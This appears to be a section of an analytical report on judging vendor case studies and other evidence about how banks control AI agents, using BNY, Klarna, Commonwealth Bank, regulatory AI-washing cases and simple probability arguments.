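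Data from many customers can also be unrepresentative. The supplier Druid AI promised "not surveys, real deployments" in *What 15 months of banking AI deployments actually reveal* (2026), which it paid for and American Banker carried. But a bank that cancels after three months contributes only three months of data to such a sample, and a bank that never gets past a pilot contributes none.

A case study loses more information when the customer has to approve it. Suppose a supplier's draft says that reviewers rejected 6% of an agent's payment corrections in its first month. The bank's lawyers worry that clients will ask about their own payments, so they replace the figure with "our people remain in control." The supplier needs the bank's permission to publish, so it accepts the change. Nobody has lied, but readers don't see the most useful number. In its BNY case study, OpenAI quotes four of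 the bank's executives but nobody who checks an agent's work.

Authors also leave "agent" and "in production" undefined. Forrester calls most deployments "agentish at best", meaning a language model with instructions and a few tools, but counts BNY's digital employees as real autonomous agents without explaining how it distinguishes the two. OpenAI credits BNY with over 125 "live use cases" in one paragraph and more than 125 "AI tools in production" in another. In either total, a tool that one team opens once a week would count the same as one that handles every payment.

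Many figures lack a baseline or a denominator. OpenAI reports that a month of daily training at BNY produced a 46% increase in the number of agents people were building. That could mean an increase from 50 agents to 73, or from 10,000 to 14,600. The figure also doesn't show how many of those agents anyone still used a month later.

Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that a US advertising self-regulator has repeatedly found productivity claims based on users' perceptions. If 200 employees each guess that an assistant saves them an hour a day, their firm can advertise 200 hours saved per day without having timed any work.

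Vendor case studies are least useful for judging controls when they claim control but report speed. OpenAI praises BNY's "governance by design", but its two headline results are the number of employees building agents and a 75% cut in legal review time. A BNY lawyer tells OpenAI that the bank must "constantly evaluate AI projects to maintain accuracy", so BNY presumably has accuracy figures, but OpenAI doesn't publish any. Speed can even be a sign of weaker control, because a bank that cuts its reviews from two minutes to ten seconds will report a larger time saving.

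### Forrester's verdict on BNY

Forrester isn't BNY's technology supplier, so its opinion ought to be more independent. Its blog post on BNY's strategy concludes, "It's working." As evidence, Forrester cites the growth from 70 to more than 130 digital employees in under a year and the bank's 2025 results: "18% adjusted CAGR", 21% growth in pre-tax income and a 13% rise in the dividend. Forrester adds, "That's not a vendor pitch."

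The conclusion doesn't follow from the earnings. Forrester doesn't explain what grew at a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of 18%, or over which years. Pre-tax income is clearer, but many things affect it. For example, custody banks earn more when markets rise because they charge some fees as a percentage of the assets they hold. BNY has about 50,000 employees, so even if 130 digital employees each did the work of ten people, they would add the equivalent of only 2.6% to the workforce.

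Forrester could have estimated the agents' contribution by comparing BNY with similar banks that use fewer agents, or BNY's own teams before and after they got one. But even a proven contribution to profit would be weak evidence that the bank controls its agents well. A bank that dismissed its reviewers would save their salaries at once, while the cost of the errors they used to catch might take months to appear.

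Forrester also has a relationship with BNY to protect. It worked with BNY for months, invited the bank to speak at its conference and ends the post by offering to help readers with their own strategies. The months of contact probably taught Forrester a lot about how BNY works, but they also make a harsh verdict less likely.

### What publication adds, in numbers

It is possible to estimate how much a published story should change a reader's mind. Suppose that half of all agent deployments have working controls, and that firms publish a case study in 40% of those cases and in 20% of the rest. For 1,000 deployments:

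| | Controls work | Controls don't work |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 500 | 500 |
| Case study published | 200 | 100 |
| No case study | 300 | 400 |

Of the 300 case studies, 200 describe deployments with working controls, so someone who picks one at random has a 67% chance of reading about controls that work, compared with 50% before. That increase is somewhat useful, but a third of the case studies still describe controls that don't work.

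In general:

odds after reading = odds before × (publication rate if controls work ÷ publication rate if they don't)

In this example, firms with working controls publish case studies twice as often as firms without them, so a published case study raises the chance that a deployment has working controls from 50% to about 67%. If only a fifth of deployments had working controls, the same publication rates would raise the chance from 20% to 33%.

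The calculation assumes that firms know whether their controls work. If they don't know, this can't affect what they decide to publish, so the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1. The case study is then no evidence of whether the controls work. This could realistically happen, because many of the developers Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark for their agents, and a reviewer's approvals don't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

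A published case study could even be evidence that a deployment lacks working controls. This would happen if firms chose which projects to publicise by how much time they saved, and weak review saved more time. For example, if half of all deployments had working controls, and firms publicised 20% of those and 30% of the rest, only 40% of publicised deployments would have working controls. The real rates are unknown, but a case study that mainly emphasises speed fits this pattern better than one that reports test results.

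### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a case where a supplier's account can be compared with later events. OpenAI's *Klarna*, an undated case study, describes the first month of a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. According to the case study, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time human agents. Customer satisfaction was on par with human service, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

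These numbers come from Klarna. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* quotes the company's press release, and OpenAI's list matches it almost word for word. Klarna was also an unusually keen customer. In *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, Hogg (2024) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Sam Altman he wanted to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig."

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality." The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. OpenAI's case study doesn't mention this change. But the reversal was only partial. Ivanova reports that Klarna then had just two of the new freelance agents and called itself "very much still AI-first." In November 2026 it announced another assistant, which finds and buys products for customers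 (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026)).

Klarna's early figures could all have been correct. Satisfaction scores can be on par overall while a minority of customers with difficult problems get much worse service, and some of them may never answer the survey. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tested the assistant and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He also praised it for not making things up.

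If the assistant mostly handled easy questions, the comparison of eleven minutes with two was misleading. Suppose easy questions made up two thirds of chats and took people five minutes each, while the remaining third took 23 minutes each. The average would be eleven minutes. An assistant that answered only the easy questions, in two minutes each, would save three minutes per question, which is a good result but much smaller than the nine minutes implied by the comparison.

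Klarna's other figures also suggest that eleven minutes was a poor measure of the work the assistant replaced. If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they work about 6.7 million minutes in total, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The eleven minutes may have included waiting time, staff may have handled several chats at once, or the assistant may have taken the shortest chats, but OpenAI's account doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

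### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

When Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a claim about its own bot, people who could check the claim challenged it within weeks. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was reducing calls to staff, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected 2,000 fewer calls a week, as reported in The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

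Staff reported the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the affected staff keep their jobs if they wished. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

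The bank didn't concede that the bot had failed, and a rise in calls doesn't prove that it had. If customers would have made 3,000 more calls a week anyway and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have received 1,000 more. The bank could have tested whether the bot reduced calls to staff by sending a random half of callers to it for a month and counting how many in each group spoke to a person. The union also had an interest in the outcome, but its account was specific and the bank reversed its decision.

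Both companies' claims were about service, which customers and call centre staff experience directly. Clients and staff are less likely to challenge a claim that a clerk approves every payment correction, because clients can't see the approval screen and the clerks may not know which errors they missed.

### Penalties for false claims

US officials call false claims about AI "AI washing." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take legal action when such claims appear in deceptive marketing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can do so when they are made to investors.

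In May 2026 the FTC reached settlements worth $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other marketing companies, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). The companies had sold an "Active Listening" service by claiming that it used an algorithm to capture and analyse people's conversations, a claim the FTC alleged was false.

Another recent case involved Air AI, whose AI agent software was advertised as able to replace sales representatives and act on its own across more than 5,000 applications, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC (2025) accused the company of deceiving customers, including about how much money they would make. Air AI settled in March 2026. *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026), a guide from the trade site Everything PR News, puts the judgment at $18 million, but the FTC suspended most of it because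 the defendants couldn't pay. They owed $50,000 for consumer relief.

The same guide describes the FTC's case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general writing and said it relied on a model tuned for academic writing. An agent that reads clean, typed invoices almost perfectly could similarly do badly on the faxes and photographs that a bank actually receives.

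Lawyers disagree about whether the FTC is still pursuing such cases. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen last year and sees growing scrutiny, including of business-to-business claims. An undated article on Mondaq argues that the FTC has largely stopped acting on claims about what AI products can do. The Cox settlement shows that it hasn't stopped completely, but the largest judgments in recent AI cases have concerned promised earnings.

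The SEC's cases are closer to banking. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 over statements about their use of AI. Neither admitted nor denied the charges (Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024)). The anonymous tracker State of AI describes a 2025 case against Presto, which sold a voice system for taking restaurant orders. The SEC found that people had to help the system far more often than Presto had suggested to investors. A bank would make a similar mistake if it understated how often staff have to help its agents.

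More SEC cases may follow. The agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that it was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI.

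None of these cases concerned a bank's description of how it controls agents, but the risk of a penalty still makes specific claims more credible than vague ones. A regulator could disprove "a person approved every correction before release" by finding exceptions, but "we maintain robust oversight" is hard to disprove. The threat of penalties deters only firms that know their controls don't work. If it cut the publication rate for deployments without working controls from 20% to 5% in the earlier example, the chance that a published deployment had working controls would be 89%.

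### What research on sponsors suggests

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies of the subject. Industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as independent research to report a positive outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.21 to 1.44, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 60% of independent studies were positive, about 79% of industry-funded ones would be.

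*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that sponsored research was also less likely to find harms. Yet the Cochrane review didn't find that sponsored trials had a higher risk of bias in their methods. One possible explanation was that their authors drew conclusions the data didn't justify. Forrester made a similar mistake when it treated BNY's earnings as proof that the bank's AI strategy was working.

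More recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. Some of this may be reasonable, since companies tend to pay for large trials of products that already look promising. Vendors likewise write about customers they expect to do well.

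*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covers trials of infant formula, found no statistically significant link between industry funding and positive conclusions. In it, 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of 11 (64%) with other declared funding. But the first rate is 1.26 times the second, which is close to Cochrane's ratio, so there may have been too few independent trials to detect a real effect.

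These results show that sponsors' interests can affect findings even in studies with comparison groups and published methods. AI case studies usually have neither, so their bias is probably larger, but these results can't provide a correction factor for it.

Software engineering researchers have a closer equivalent. They often use company reports and blog posts, which they call grey literature because no academic reviewers have checked them. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017) recommends judging such a source by its producer's authority, its method, its objectivity and its date, among other things. But *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) found only seven studies that had used specific criteria to assess the quality of these sources.

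*A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026) uses a version of the 2017 checklist that includes a question about whether authors have a personal interest, such as working for the vendor of a tool they compare. OpenAI's BNY case study would score well on some of the checklist's questions, because the publisher is well known, the bank is named and the executives have relevant jobs. It would fail the questions about whether the method and limitations are stated, and OpenAI plainly has an interest. Adding up the points would be a mistake, because a well-known publisher doesn't make up for a missing method.

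### Reasons to believe a case study

Listed banks have good reasons to avoid outright lies. A false statement can bring an SEC case, and Fleischaker notes that investors have filed several AI-washing lawsuits this year. These legal risks discourage false claims most when the claims matter to the share price. Woodcock's stated concern is "material information", and the approval rule for one payment agent at a bank of BNY's size may not be material.

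A bank would also struggle to sustain a large fabrication. About 50,000 people work at BNY, and many of them would know if the bank had no digital employees. Commonwealth Bank's staff publicly contradicted their employer within weeks. But employees are less able to correct a claim about an error rate that only a few managers have seen.

Details that appear in several accounts deserve some extra trust, particularly when the writers have different interests. OpenAI, Microsoft, Forrester and several newspapers all say that BNY's digital employees have logins and human managers. But most of them relied on the same executives, so their agreement mainly shows that the bank has given the same account for more than a year, during which reporters had chances to find a contradiction.

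The best argument for relying on a vendor-reported case study is that readers can judge a design without trusting its author. SCBX paid for the paper by Tang and colleagues, but any engineer can check why an idempotency key prevents double refunds. A single true example can also prove that something is possible. BNY's example shows that a systemically important bank can give software its own login and manager, which a banker might have doubted, and it shows this whether or not BNY is typical.

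### Sorting the claims

The trust a claim deserves depends on what it is about. Claims in case studies fall roughly into four types, and each needs more evidence than the one above it in this table:

| Type | Example | Evidence it needs | Is a case study enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The bank has an agent that corrects country codes | A named bank, a date, and staff or clients who have dealt with the agent | Usually |
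| Design | A person must approve each correction | The written rule, and an explanation of what stops the agent from skipping it | Often, if it gives enough detail |
| Operation | A person approved every correction from January to June | An independent tester's comparison of payments with approvals over that period | Rarely |
| Effect | Fewer wrong payments go out than before | Error rates measured the same way with and without the agent | Hardly ever |

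Readers can easily mistake one type of claim for another. For example, BNY's statement that every action is "fully auditable" is a claim about design. If BNY said that auditors had checked 500 logged actions against the payment system and found all of them there, that would be a claim about operation.

A control can also be in use without reducing errors, since clerks can approve every correction and still miss most of the mistakes. To show that the control works, the bank needs to know the error rate before it introduced the agent, and ideally it should keep processing some comparable payments the old way for a while. It also needs to find errors that reviewers missed, for instance by planting some and checking how many get through.

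A bank that wants to buy an agent can reduce the selection problem by asking the supplier for a list of every customer that went live in, say, the first quarter of last year. It can then choose whom to call, rather than calling the two customers the supplier recommends. The customers that have since stopped using the product will probably be the most informative. A supplier may refuse on grounds of confidentiality, but it could still report how many customers have stopped.

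### Certificates and assurance reports

Firms can also pay an outsider to check their controls. KPMG, for example, is certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, set controls and review whether its process works. A certification body examines the documents and then checks whether staff follow the process. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

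The certificate therefore gives some evidence, but only that the management process is operating. Its scope may also be limited to one product or office.

An assurance report can give more detail than a case study. Many technology suppliers give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. A Type 2 report is much closer to what a customer needs than a case study is.

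The accountant's report still has limits. The supplier pays the accountant, chooses which systems and criteria to include, and may leave out subcontractors, such as the company that runs the language model. Its findings also depend on customers doing their part, for example by removing the logins of people who leave. A clean report could show that only authorised engineers changed the agent's software all year without covering whether the agent's answers were right. Suppliers usually share these reports only in confidence, so when a case study mentions one, the public usually can't see any exceptions the accountant found.

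### How much a clean test proves

A tester who finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate but can't conclude that it is zero. If a control fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 tests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

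Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean tests

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an auditor checks 25 approvals and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. That may be acceptable for a rule about meeting minutes, but not for one that governs large payments.

The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. Sending the agent the same false address 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. The rule is also little help in estimating the risk from attackers, who look for the one email that works instead of sending typical ones.

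Even a small test can be much more informative than a published success story. Suppose a good control fails once in 1,000 uses and a bad one fails once in 20, and a bank is equally likely to have either. A good control would pass all 60 of 60 tests about 94% of the time, and a bad one about 5% of the time. Passing all 60 would raise the chance that the control is good from 50% to 95%, compared with 67% for the case study in the earlier example.

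That assumes the bank would have published the result whatever it was. If it ran 15 sets of 60 tests on a bad control and published only a clean set, there would be about a 50% chance that it had at least one to publish. A supplier that reports a clean test should also report how many tests it ran, and ideally an outsider should record the plan before testing starts.
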